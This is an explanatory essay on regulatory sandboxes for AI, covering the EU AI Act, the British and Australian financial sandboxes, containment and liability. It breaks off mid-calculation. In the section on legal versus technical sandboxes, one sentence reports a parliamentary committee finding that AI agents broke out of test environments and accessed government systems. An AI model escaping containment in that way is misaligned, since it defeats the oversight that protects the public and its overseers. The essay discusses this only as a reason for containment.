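# Regulatory sandboxes for testing AI systems, including potentially malicious AI

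## What a regulatory sandbox is

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a public authority supervises the test of a new product on agreed terms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016, for financial technology, and authorities responsible for medical devices, data protection and AI have since set up their own. *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a worldwide survey by the think tank Datasphere Initiative, counted 31 national sandboxes for AI as of January 2025. Only 12 were running; most of the others were in preparation or had finished.

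The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox in Britain called the AI Airlock. Its second phase includes TORTUS, a tool that listens to clinicians' conversations with patients and drafts clinical notes, which the clinician checks before they enter the patient's record. Plain dictation tools face lighter rules than software that influences treatment, and it is not always obvious which category a tool belongs to. The developer also wants to keep improving the model after release. According to *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the Airlock is a place to work out how often such a model can change without endangering patients or overburdening its developer with procedure.

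Most of the field's vocabulary fits this case. The company behind TORTUS is the provider, meaning the person or body that develops an AI system, or pays someone else to, and offers it under its own name. The MHRA acts as the competent authority, the public body legally in charge of a sandbox. Trying the tool in actual consultations before general release would be real-world testing. If the MHRA eased a legal consequence during the test, through a waiver, a restricted licence or protection from fines, that would be regulatory relief. Regulatory learning is what the agency finds out about updating such models and then uses to improve its rules or guidance. In the European Union, a version that influenced treatment could count as a high-risk AI system, one in the categories that carry the main safety duties under the EU AI Act of 2024. Its provider would then need a conformity assessment, the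 procedure that shows whether such a system meets the legal requirements.

### Legal arrangement or isolated computer

Financial regulators borrowed the word "sandbox" from programmers. A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program under test can reach or damage. The operating system gives the program a fixed share of memory and disk space, and usually blocks or restricts its access to the network and the rest of the machine. A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer for the program to run on. Security researchers open suspected viruses in such environments to see what they do.

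A regulatory sandbox consists of permissions, duties and documents, and does not by itself isolate a system. A firm can spend months discussing its recruitment software with a regulator without any special computer. Isolated machines are also used outside regulatory sandboxes, for example by virus researchers. Some projects need both a regulator and an isolated machine. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Ahern (2025) describes how a developer inside a regulatory sandbox could run a trained system in isolation, find faults and correct them before the system enters live operations.

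Confusing a regulatory sandbox with a technical one is most dangerous with potentially malicious AI: AI that someone has built to do harm, that its users can turn to harm, or that may pursue harmful ends itself. An agreement about liability will not stop a program from sending data through an open network connection, and an isolated computer does not entitle a firm to try software on patients. A risky test needs containment, the technical and organisational measures that keep the system from affecting anything outside the test. Containment is particularly important for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something gravely harmful, such as breaking into a defended network. Evaluators can test for that ability on a cyber range, a simulated network where attack and defence touch no real systems. However, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's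 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

### From application to exit

Schemes differ a good deal in what they offer, but most follow the same steps. The provider applies, explaining its product and the problem it wants to solve. When the French data protection authority, CNIL (2023), invited projects that used AI in public services, it asked applicants to describe the legal or technical issues they had met. It wanted products still under development so that applicants could build in its recommendations.

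The authority then selects participants, usually admitting a small group at a time. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a comparison of AI sandboxes in five jurisdictions by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that groups usually include four to twenty organisations and that some schemes favour start-ups and smaller firms. Next, the authority and each participant agree on a sandbox plan, which sets the test's aims, conditions, methods and duration.

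The supervised test may last from three months to two years. The authority and the participant meet regularly during the test, and the authority can intervene. Under the EU AI Act, it can suspend a test, permanently if necessary, when it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that the provider cannot reduce. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the participant's activities and results. Some authorities publish their lessons, while others share them only within government. *Article 58* of the Act requires the European Commission to set common principles for the whole process, from eligibility to exit and termination.

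### What the authority offers

An authority may offer advice, relief from rules, access to data or facilities, or supervised live testing. Many schemes combine several of these, and readers cannot tell from the word "sandbox" alone which ones a scheme offers.

DSIT describes most sandboxes in Britain as advisory. Advice can still change a product. The Future of Privacy Forum describes how CNIL worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. People can type anything into such a tool, which makes it hard to follow data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should process no more personal data than its purpose requires. CNIL left the rules unchanged and recommended standard prompts that steer users towards entering as little personal data as possible, and filters to block terms related to sensitive data.

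Relief changes the firm's legal position. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant up to two years of exemptions from state rules, caps on fines, or time to correct a breach before any penalty. An authority can grant relief only within its own powers, so a Utah waiver, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, gives no protection under Californian or federal law.

Other schemes mainly provide resources. The Datasphere Initiative calls these "operational" sandboxes, and its examples include a Colombian one in which public bodies pool data to identify flood-prone areas and estimate poverty. In Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, model developers and outside testers work from a shared catalogue of technical tests. Ahern suggests that offering computing power and synthetic data (artificial records used in place of personal ones) could attract start-ups.

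Supervised live testing puts the product in front of actual users. It often depends on relief from existing law, which may forbid what the firm wants to try. For example, British rules on medical radiation require an identifiable, registered professional to be accountable for each exposure and for interpreting the scan, so AI can draft a radiology report but cannot issue one alone. DSIT's proposed AI Growth Lab would let ministers modify such a rule for a closely monitored pilot. TORTUS faces no comparable obstacle as long as a clinician reviews its notes.

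### Pilots, testbeds, clinical trials and licences

A pilot scheme becomes part of a regulatory sandbox when an authority supervises it on terms that both sides have agreed. Any organisation can run a pilot without involving a regulator. For example, a hospital might try new software on one ward.

A testbed is a facility for finding out whether something works, and its operator need not be a regulator. The EU has four "testing and experimentation facilities" for AI, one each for farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing and smart cities. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) describes them as physical and virtual spaces with technical support. These facilities suit early prototypes. Ahern, following OECD advice, places regulatory sandboxes at levels 7 to 9 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, where a product is close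 to the market.

Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, modelled his 2015 proposal for financial sandboxes on clinical trials. Organisers of both limit how many people they expose and set the plan in advance. But a clinical trial typically compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who do not, and recruits enough of them to measure the difference. A sandbox usually involves a handful of firms, each with its own product and no comparison group. It is therefore much better at showing how the law applies to a product than how well the product works.

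A sandbox gives temporary permission, whereas a licence gives standing permission to a firm or product that meets the requirements. In finance, where firms need approval before they trade, a sandbox can let them test without the full licence. This is less relevant under the AI Act, since most providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves and don't need a licence. They also don't receive a certificate of conformity from the sandbox. Ahern stresses that an exit report must count in the provider's favour during conformity assessment but creates no legal presumption that the system complies.

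### The regulator's problem of timing

In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course easily, but they know little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and users have adapted to the technology and change has become difficult. One response is technology assessment, in which experts try to anticipate the broad social consequences. Longo and colleagues contrast this with the sandbox, where an authority watches one product in practice.

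Regulators in the Philippines learned this way before anyone used the term "regulatory sandbox". In 2004 the country's central bank let two telecommunications companies offer mobile money under relaxed rules and close oversight, and five years later it issued general guidelines on electronic money. Utah moved faster with AI. Its AI office spent its first six months on mental health, and the state then passed a law on mental health chatbots.

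Sandboxes ease the Collingridge problem but don't remove it. Most of a product's design is already settled by readiness level 7, so the regulator gets involved fairly late. A small test also cannot reveal harms that appear only at scale, such as the effect on jobseekers when thousands of employers adopt the same screening tool. In the EU, legislators wrote the rules first, in the AI Act, and the Act's sandboxes mainly help people apply them. Ahern treats the Act itself as Europe's answer to the Collingridge problem.

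### The EU definition and the quarrel over advice

Article 3(55) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework that a competent authority sets up so that providers and prospective providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system, in real-world conditions where appropriate. The work follows a sandbox plan, lasts for a limited time and takes place under regulatory supervision. Every member state must establish at least one sandbox or take part in one with other states. Ahern fears that differences between the national schemes will encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which firms choose the jurisdiction with the most lenient rules or supervisor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, is intended to bring closer coordination and allows the EU's AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level.

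The definition does not include relief from rules. Elsewhere, the Act protects participants from administrative fines if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, but the law otherwise still binds them. Whether this is enough to make a sandbox is disputed. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2026) examines whether the Act's instruments let firms test under lighter constraints or mainly give them somewhere to talk to regulators.

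An OECD policy note of 2020 treated relief from legal requirements as essential, describing sandboxes as a limited form of waiver or flexibility. A scheme that only gives advice does not qualify by that standard, and CNIL told applicants that its own programme "is not a regulatory sandbox" because data protection law does not let it lift legal constraints, even temporarily. European Commission staff have taken the opposite position, that a sandbox must involve an authority but need not offer a derogation. The OECD's more recent wording, "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time", does not mention waivers. The think tank CIPL (2025) goes furthest in this direction and calls a well-designed sandbox "collaborative compliance", in which regulator and participant work out together how to meet the law.

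Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that advice alone was not enough and sought powers to modify rules. The government nevertheless began with an advisory AI Growth Lab in June 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026), but confirmed in an answer to Parliament that it planned to legislate. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, had urged the government to help firms understand existing rules instead of suspending safeguards. It also warned of "risk washing", where passing through an official scheme makes a product look safer than it is.

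The broader definition is more useful, provided that a test takes place. A trial can be supervised, limited in time and subject to agreed terms without waiving any rules. A scheme in which officials only answer legal questions is closer to a helpdesk, however valuable the answers. The label also affects how people interpret the evidence. The Datasphere Initiative lists CNIL's programme as a regulatory sandbox, which contradicts CNIL's own description. DSIT argues for changing rules by citing a 40% gain in speed to market from the Financial Conduct Authority's innovation programme, but the sandbox was only one part of that programme.

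## What financial regulators learned from their sandboxes

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for ten years, longer than anyone else. The World Bank's *Four years and counting* recorded 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries by 2020. More than half opened in 2018 and 2019, before economists had measured whether sandboxes worked. Many followed the example of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Australia chose a very different design and attracted few firms.

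### How the British sandbox works

In Britain a firm usually needs authorisation from the FCA before carrying out regulated activities such as lending or transferring money. Getting it takes time and money, and investors can be reluctant to fund a financial start-up without it. The sandbox lets a start-up obtain a narrower permission, try its product on a small number of real customers, and seek full permission once it has results to show. Established firms can apply too.

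The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five criteria that applicants must meet. The product must belong to British financial services, be genuinely innovative and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm must be ready to test, and it must need the sandbox. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, an applicant has a stronger case if the product does not easily fit existing rules, or if full authorisation would cost too much for a short test. The case is weaker if the applicant already has a dedicated supervisor at the FCA, employs a large compliance team, or could answer its question without testing on real customers.

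At first the FCA admitted firms in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year, and applicants had to wait for a window to open. After the seventh and last cohort, in 2021, it began to accept applications all year. King's *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox* reports that the Kalifa Review of British fintech had recommended this change. A panel of senior FCA staff now decides on each application that passes an initial check. The target for this stage is 8 to 12 weeks, and applicants cannot appeal, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*.

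Each firm admitted to the sandbox gets a case officer, who helps to design the test and explains how the rules apply. Admission does not exempt the firm from those rules. Most start-ups have needed a restricted authorisation, the tool the FCA has used most often. The firm must still meet the conditions for authorisation, but in proportion to what it plans to do, and it can serve customers only up to the volume in its testing plan. Even so, several start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance could not meet the initial requirements for becoming an insurer. Their alternative was to act as intermediaries and find an established insurer to carry the risk.

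The FCA has other tools for firms that are unsure of a rule or cannot comply with it. It can issue individual guidance on how it would interpret a requirement in that particular test. It can also waive or modify one of its own rules if the rule is too difficult to meet for the purposes of the test, but it cannot waive national or international law. Where neither guidance nor a waiver is possible, it can write a "no enforcement action" letter. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the letter restricts only the FCA's own disciplinary action and expires with the test, and customers keep any claims against the firm. Officials also offer informal steers on early ideas, but firms follow these at their own risk because the FCA may change its mind.

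### A house-sale guarantee in the sandbox

One early participant promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days. If it failed, it would give the customer an interest-free loan of 95% of the house's market value. The FCA described the test in 2017 without naming the firm.

Like every applicant, the firm had to meet the five criteria before a case officer started working with it on the test. The firm wanted to find out how many people would take up the guarantee, whether they liked the service, and whether it could sell houses within 90 days.

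The guarantee was also the main danger. The loan on a £300,000 house would be £285,000, so a small firm that missed the deadline on a few houses could owe more than it had. The FCA therefore made the firm hold capital beyond the normal regulatory requirement to cover the loans it might have to make. The firm could work out this amount in advance because it knew how many guarantees it had given and how much each could cost.

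Demand was higher than the firm had expected. The firm used customers' comments to test different pricing structures and settled on a price that gave customers better value.

The FCA's account of this firm stops there, but all participants follow the same exit process. Each firm submits a final report on its results and next steps. If it held a restricted authorisation, it can then apply for a permanent one. Every firm must also have a plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm in the first year used its plan because too few customers had signed up.

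The FCA also tailored other safeguards to the product. Several firms sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back. One of them moved pounds into South African rand in under an hour, at rates 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. But digital currencies fluctuate in value and transfers can go missing, so the FCA required many of these firms to guarantee a full refund of any money lost.

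### The FCA's own figures

The first two cohorts drew 146 applications. In October 2017 the FCA reported that it had accepted 50 (its later statistics give 55) and that 41 of the 50 had tested or were testing. The other nine never started, some because they could not secure a partner they needed. Other firms had to change their tests because banks refused to open accounts for them, a problem the FCA could observe through the sandbox but not solve there.

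In the first cohort, 75% of firms completed their tests, and around 90% of those were continuing towards a wider launch. If the cohort had 24 members, as the later statistics indicate, about 18 of the 69 applicants completed tests and about 16 were continuing towards launch. The FCA did not say how many had launched. At least 40% of the firms that finished received investment during or after the test, and about a third of the firms that tested changed their business model significantly as a result.

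The FCA took these numbers as an early sign of success. They are encouraging, but the FCA had picked the firms for their promise, and some would have found investors and customers anyway.

The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a response to a freedom of information request, extended the record of applications to March 2026. The table leaves out January to March 2024, for which there is no separate figure.

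| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 7 (2016–2021) | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Acceptances fell sharply when the FCA replaced cohorts with applications at any time. Part of the fall may come from the way the FCA counts. Its public list includes a firm only once testing begins, it calculated some of the figures from published totals, and some applicants may still have been waiting for a decision. Even so, the change has not given firms a better chance of getting in. Applications almost tripled in the latest year, while acceptances fell slightly.

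### Did entry help firms raise money and survive?

Researchers need a comparison group to separate the effect of the sandbox from the quality of its participants. The best-known study to attempt this comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) used data from 2014 to mid-2019 to follow firms in the first five British cohorts. Their later revision added survival data up to early 2022. The FCA had accepted 118 firms into those cohorts, and 56 remained after the researchers removed large companies and firms with incomplete records.

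Their main comparison uses the fact that firms entered at different times. A firm that joined in 2016 can be compared with one that the FCA also accepted, but only in 2018. In simplified form, the calculation is:

log(1 + capital raised) = β × (1 after entry, 0 before) + firm effect + quarter effect + error

The firm effect accounts for traits of a firm that stay constant, such as its industry. The quarter effect accounts for changes that affect all firms at once, such as a boom in venture capital. The coefficient β measures how a firm's funding changed after entry, relative to firms that had not yet entered.

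Funding rose by about 15%, or some $700,000 for the average deal. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. The second result is easier to interpret, because the size of the percentage effect on funding depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The units matter because firms raised nothing in most quarters and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. The effect was also positive in other statistical models.

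Cornelli and colleagues then compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 fintech companies that had never taken part, matched by age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. The funding result was almost the same. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the matched firms. After adjusting for company characteristics, the researchers estimated that the sandbox firms' failure rate was 14 percentage points lower. Sandbox firms also became slightly more likely to obtain patents.

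Funding rose more for young companies than for old ones, and more from foreign and first-time investors than from those who already knew the firm. It rose less when the chief executive had a background in law or financial regulation. The researchers conclude that the sandbox reassures investors who know little about a firm and reduces the burden of understanding the rules for inexperienced founders. That explanation fits the pattern well, but investors may simply have treated admission as a seal of approval, which regulators regularly deny it is.

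Selection could explain some of these results. The FCA's panel looks for innovative products that are ready to test, and researchers cannot match firms on qualities that only the panel has seen. The FCA also keeps the names of rejected applicants secret, so some of them may be in the comparison group. If the panel rejected weaker firms, including them would make the sandbox look more effective than it was.

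Comparing early with late entrants avoids much of this problem, because the FCA accepted all of them. But firms choose when to apply, and a firm might apply just as its product is ready and it is about to look for investors, or delay raising money until it has been admitted. Cornelli and colleagues found no rise in funding before entry and few systematic differences between the cohorts. These findings are reassuring, but 56 firms are too few to rule out an effect of timing. The survival figures are weaker evidence than the funding figures because they come only from comparing sandbox firms with firms outside it.

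Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a less favourable conclusion. They had company accounts for 46 sandbox firms and funding data for 38, and matched each firm with one outside the sandbox. Sandbox firms did better than the matched firms, but the study found no evidence that they did better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the sandbox was good at picking companies that were already strong.

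They did find that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry and raised more money, perhaps because competitors could copy a solution the FCA had already accepted. However, the sandbox firms came from about 5% of industries, which contained roughly half of the high-growth start-ups in the data, so some of these industries might have kept growing without a sandbox.

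Hellmann and colleagues had funding data for only 38 sandbox firms, so they could easily have missed a gain of the size the earlier study reported. Together, the studies make it likely that admission helped some young firms raise money. It is much less certain that the test itself made them better businesses. The FCA set up the sandbox to promote competition in the interests of consumers, but Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to measure whether consumers gained.

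### Australia's exemption

In December 2016 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) opened a sandbox that required no individual approval. An unlicensed firm that met the published conditions could start testing after notifying ASIC. InvestorDaily (2017) reported that a firm could test for up to 12 months and serve up to 100 retail clients. The firm had to make disclosures to customers and have arrangements for compensating them. ASIC did not ask whether the product was new or useful. It could withdraw the exemption from a firm that behaved badly, but it did not supervise participants and assigned no staff to monitor them.

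Only four firms had used Australia's fintech sandbox exemption after a year, and *A Better Model for Australia's Enhanced FinTech Sandbox* (Didenko, 2021) reports a total of seven after almost four years. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had accepted more than three times that number in its sandbox's first cohort alone.

Parliament replaced the scheme in 2020 with an "enhanced" sandbox, which allows 24 months of testing and covers more services. Firms now have to apply and show that the product is innovative and that its public benefit outweighs any harm to consumers. If ASIC does not respond within 30 days, the exemption starts on the 31st day. All participants get the same exemption and limits, whatever their business.

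More firms showed interest this time, but few were accepted or went on to obtain a licence. The Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) reports 103 applications since 2020, of which ASIC accepted 19. Of the other 84, 48 failed because of incomplete information, 22 because of poor risk management, and 14 because they did not meet the entry criteria. Of the 16 firms that have left the sandbox, 12 appear to have closed and only one has obtained a financial services licence. Most of the surviving firms operate under another company's licence, which is quicker and cheaper than getting their own.

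Participants generally liked the start of the process, because ASIC answered within a month and they could try an idea on customers without paying for a licence. The problems came at the end, and an industry association called the scheme a "bridge to nowhere". Time in the sandbox did not count towards a licence application, and a firm whose two years ran out before ASIC had decided on its licence could not continue on its own.

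ASIC also learned little. Participants have no duty to report on their progress, and when ASIC asked for reports anyway, it received none. It does not track what happens to firms afterwards, so nobody can say why so many closed. The Australian Treasury compares the closures with the 40% of British firms that had received investment, but a company can raise money and still fail. The 75% survival rate among British sandbox firms is a closer comparison, although it comes from a different market and different years. The Australian review also did not compare sandbox firms with similar firms outside the sandbox.

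Didenko argues that Australia should change its model and authorise participants, as Britain does. Australia's low take-up would not prove this on its own, because Singapore's central bank approves participants and by 2021 had still accepted only twelve into the scheme it opened in 2016. It has also introduced a fast track for low-risk products and a version that comes with a grant. The Australian Treasury warns against judging a sandbox by its number of participants, since one or two highly innovative firms may matter more than many ordinary ones. The stronger argument against the Australian design is that it gave firms no route to a licence and gave the regulator almost no information.

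The Australian Government accepted that case in its *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), published in September, and agreed to repeal the sandbox legislation so that ASIC can design a more flexible scheme with its existing powers. It has not set a date. The review had recommended case managers, compulsory reporting, a closer link to licensing and relief tailored to each firm. These changes would bring Australia much closer to the British model.

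### What a sandbox costs the regulator

The Australian scheme's low cost was part of its problem. As of early 2026, ASIC had four people in its Innovation Hub, which runs the sandbox alongside other work. ASIC does not provide dedicated case officers. The Australian Treasury describes the approach of regulators that do, such as the FCA, as highly resource-intensive.

In early 2019, the World Bank and CGAP, a partnership that works on access to finance for poor people, surveyed regulators and received 31 responses from 28 countries. CGAP reported that running a sandbox may cost more than $1 million. A small authority might do more good by spending that money elsewhere, for instance on processing ordinary licence applications faster.

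Including more regulators in a sandbox can spare firms from dealing with each one separately, but the regulators then have to coordinate with each other. South Africa's financial sandbox involves eight. The Australian Treasury, citing the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), notes that coordination alone does not easily align their different legal mandates, particularly when no formal arrangement settles whose priorities come first and who pays. AI products raise the same difficulty because a single product, such as a medical chatbot, may concern a medicines regulator, a data protection authority and a consumer agency.

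### From financial products to AI

The FCA's tests of automated financial advice are the closest to tests of AI systems. Unsuitable advice can cost customers their savings, so the FCA usually had qualified advisers check the software's output. In one test, the customer received an automated report immediately but was told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. This let the firm test the whole automated process while an adviser could still catch a mistake before it did any damage. In a test of debt advice, an experienced adviser corrected the recommendations before the client received them, and the firm could use the corrections to improve the algorithm.

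AI sandboxes can adopt this arrangement almost unchanged. TORTUS, the note-taking tool in Britain's medical sandbox, already depends on a clinician to check each note. But a test with a checker measures how well the software and the checker work together, so if the firm plans to remove the checker at launch, the authority also needs to know how often the software made mistakes before anyone corrected them.

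Financial regulators have changed the sandbox format for AI. In 2025 the FCA opened a "Supercharged Sandbox", where firms develop AI models on NVIDIA computing equipment using synthetic data, so they can find faults before any consumer is involved. According to the Australian Treasury, older sandboxes often helped a product reach the market, whereas AI sandboxes mainly help firms and regulators work out how existing rules, oversight and risk management should apply to the technology.

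The incentive to join a financial sandbox is harder to reproduce for AI. British firms joined a scheme that could lead to full authorisation, which they needed anyway. Most providers of high-risk AI in the EU need no licence, so a sandbox offers them an exit report and some protection from fines instead. If those benefits don't attract them, an AI sandbox could end up with as few firms as Australia's first financial sandbox.

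Another advantage of financial tests is that the regulator can usually measure the possible harm in money. Australia limits a participant's total exposure to customers to A$5 million and, for certain products, each retail client's exposure to A$10,000. The British house-sale firm held capital against its guarantees, and firms could refund a lost transfer, but a refund cannot undo an injury caused by a wrong medical note. Limiting the number of customers may not help much either, because the people at risk from an AI system are often not its customers. Recruitment software sold to one large employer has a single customer but may reject thousands of applicants.

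About a third of the firms that tested in the FCA's first cohort changed their products during the test. But a firm knows when it has changed a price or a contract, whereas retraining an AI model can alter its behaviour in ways the developer neither intended nor noticed. Many AI products also run on another company's model, which that company may update at any time. By the end of a six-month test, customers may be using a system that behaves differently from the one the authority examined at the start.

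The most serious difference between a payments test and an AI test is that AI models can be copied. A firm can end a payments test by returning the money and closing the accounts, and an AI provider can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But if the provider has published the model's files, or someone has stolen them, other people can keep running copies that neither the provider nor the authority can recall. An AI agent with internet access may also affect outside systems before anyone stops the test. Limiting the test to 100 customers prevents neither problem, so the authority has to require containment before the test begins.

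## Deciding what legal relief to give

Containment reduces the harm a test can do, but a test on real people always carries some risk. Before the test starts, the authority has to decide which laws will still apply to the participant and who will pay if someone gets hurt. Its options range from advice, which leaves the law as it is, to immunity from claims by injured people.

The right choice depends on what is holding the firm back. A firm that does not understand a rule needs an explanation. Protection from fines helps a firm that fears being fined for an honest mistake, and a firm needs a waiver if a rule forbids its test. Some firms face no legal obstacle. *How different jurisdictions approach AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds it unclear whether participants in Singapore's sandboxes get any relief, since Singapore has no general AI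 law to relieve them from.

### From advice to immunity

An authority can usually give guidance under its ordinary powers. Small firms without specialist lawyers gain the most, and their competitors gain too if the authority publishes its advice. The public keeps all its legal protection. The firm bears the risk that the advice is wrong or that someone else reads the law differently. For example, a data protection authority might tell a recruitment firm that its use of applicants' data is lawful, but a court could still find that the software discriminates.

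A firm protected from fines must still follow the rule, so the authority can still order it to correct a fault or stop. The firm can also be more open about problems. If it discovers that its software rejects too many older applicants, for example, it can report this without risking a fine. But the protection also gives firms less reason to be careful. A regulator with discretion over its own fines can promise not to impose them, but binding other regulators normally requires legislation.

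A waiver lets a firm do something that a rule would otherwise forbid. American transport regulations are often written for vehicles with human drivers. A company with a waiver can test a vehicle that breaks such a rule, while its competitors must still comply. The people whom the rule protected bear the risk, so the authority should require a substitute safeguard, such as a remote operator who can stop the vehicle. The authority also needs a legal power to set the rule aside, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has for its own rules.

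Immunity from liability is the strongest relief. An accident can no longer bankrupt the firm or its investors, but the injured person bears the loss, perhaps with help from a health service or an insurer. A regulator normally cannot cancel one private person's claim against another, so a legislature would have to grant the immunity, and constitutional or human rights law might limit it.

### Article 57(12) of the AI Act

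The EU chose to protect sandbox participants from fines. Paragraph 12 of *Article 57* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act bars authorities from fining participants for breaching the Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follow the competent authority's guidance in good faith. Participants remain liable, under EU and national law, for any damage the experiment causes to third parties.

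The protection in Article 57(12) can be valuable because, for most breaches by a provider, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for a small firm). But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A firm that tests its software only on old records in a laboratory therefore gains little from the protection.

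Protection under other laws depends on who supervises the test. If a data protection authority was actively involved and gave guidance on compliance, the participant is also protected from fines under data protection law. Article 57 requires national authorities to associate data protection authorities with any sandbox project that uses personal data. However, attending occasional meetings may not count as active involvement, so a participant should have each regulator's role written into the plan.

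The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective providers. Read literally, the sentence on fines might not protect a company that already sells an AI system and joins the sandbox to test a new version. Legislators probably did not intend this, since the Act opens its sandboxes to both groups, but a cautious company would ask the authority to confirm in writing whether the protection applies.

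### An accident in an emergency department

Suppose a start-up tests software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems already apply. The Act classes such software as high-risk. The sandbox plan limits the test to adults in one hospital and requires a nurse to see every patient within 15 minutes, whatever the ranking. The data protection authority helps supervise the test and advises on patient records. The medical device regulator takes no part.

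A 52-year-old woman arrives with nausea and back pain, and the software ranks her as low priority. A nurse sees her after ten minutes and accepts the ranking. The woman then waits three hours with an untreated heart attack, which leaves her with permanent heart damage and costs her €600,000 in care and lost earnings. Investigators find that the training data included very few women with her symptoms.

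The start-up kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance, so it cannot be fined under the AI Act, even if its training data fell short of the Act's standards. It also cannot be fined under data protection law, because the data protection authority was actively involved. The medical device regulator was not actively involved, so it can still impose any fine that its own law allows. Article 57(12) covers only providers and prospective providers, so it does not protect the hospital.

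The patient can sue the start-up, but Article 57(12) does not guarantee that she will win. In an ordinary negligence claim, she would have to show that the start-up was careless and that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage to her heart. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and requires proof only that a defect caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it did neither, so a court might have to decide whether a supervised test on patients counts as putting the software into service.

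Meanwhile, the authority must make sure the start-up deals with the risk. It could require a heart test for every patient with similar symptoms, or restrict the software to less urgent cases. If no measure works, the authority can suspend the trial, and must inform the EU's AI Office if it does.

If the start-up had installed a new version of the model a week earlier without the approval that the plan required, it would have lost its protection from fines, even if the old version would have made the same mistake. Article 57(12) makes no exception for harmless departures from the plan, although an authority could take the circumstances into account when setting a fine.

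Even if the patient wins in court, she may not receive full compensation. If the start-up has €200,000 and no insurance, she could be €400,000 short unless the hospital is liable too. Article 57 does not require participants to carry insurance, so an authority that admits a small firm to a dangerous test should make insurance a condition of the sandbox plan.

### Should liability wait until the product is on the market?

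Some legal scholars think Europe should go further and protect developers from liability during the test. The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023) summarises the case made by Jon Truby of Qatar University and several co-authors. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm its AI causes, however careful the developer was. The developer of a "black box" system, whose workings are hard to examine, cannot rule out harm in advance, so Truby and his co-authors argue that strict liability would amount to an outright ban on developing such systems.

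In their scheme, developers would test such a system under supervision and become liable only after testing succeeded. Strict liability would still apply on the open market, where it would give businesses and customers legal certainty. The authority's controls would limit the danger during the test, and the authority and developers would learn from working together. According to The Regulatory Review, the scholars expect developers to attempt riskier systems that may also bring greater benefits.

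There is a good economic argument for limiting developers' liability. Most of the benefit of a test may go to other people, such as future patients who get safer software and competitors who learn from the published results. If the developer alone pays for every accident, it may run fewer tests than society would want. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports a similar criticism of Article 57(12), that continued liability may deter developers from joining.

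A firm that tests on people is liable whether or not it is in a sandbox, and outside one it has no special protection from fines. Liability alone is therefore a poor reason to avoid the sandbox, unless the firm would otherwise not test on people at all. A firm might also worry that the sandbox will produce records that an injured person could use in court. Clear confidentiality rules would address this narrower concern better than immunity would.

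The main objection to Truby's proposal is that people injured in the experiment would bear the losses it causes. The woman in the emergency department did not choose to develop the software and will not share in its profits. She may not have known that it was ranking her. Under the proposal she would have no claim against the start-up, though she might still have one against the hospital.

Immunity would also weaken the start-up's reason to prevent the accident. Suppose an extra check costs €30,000 and cuts the chance of a €600,000 injury during the test from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is:

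(0.10 − 0.02) × €600,000 = €48,000

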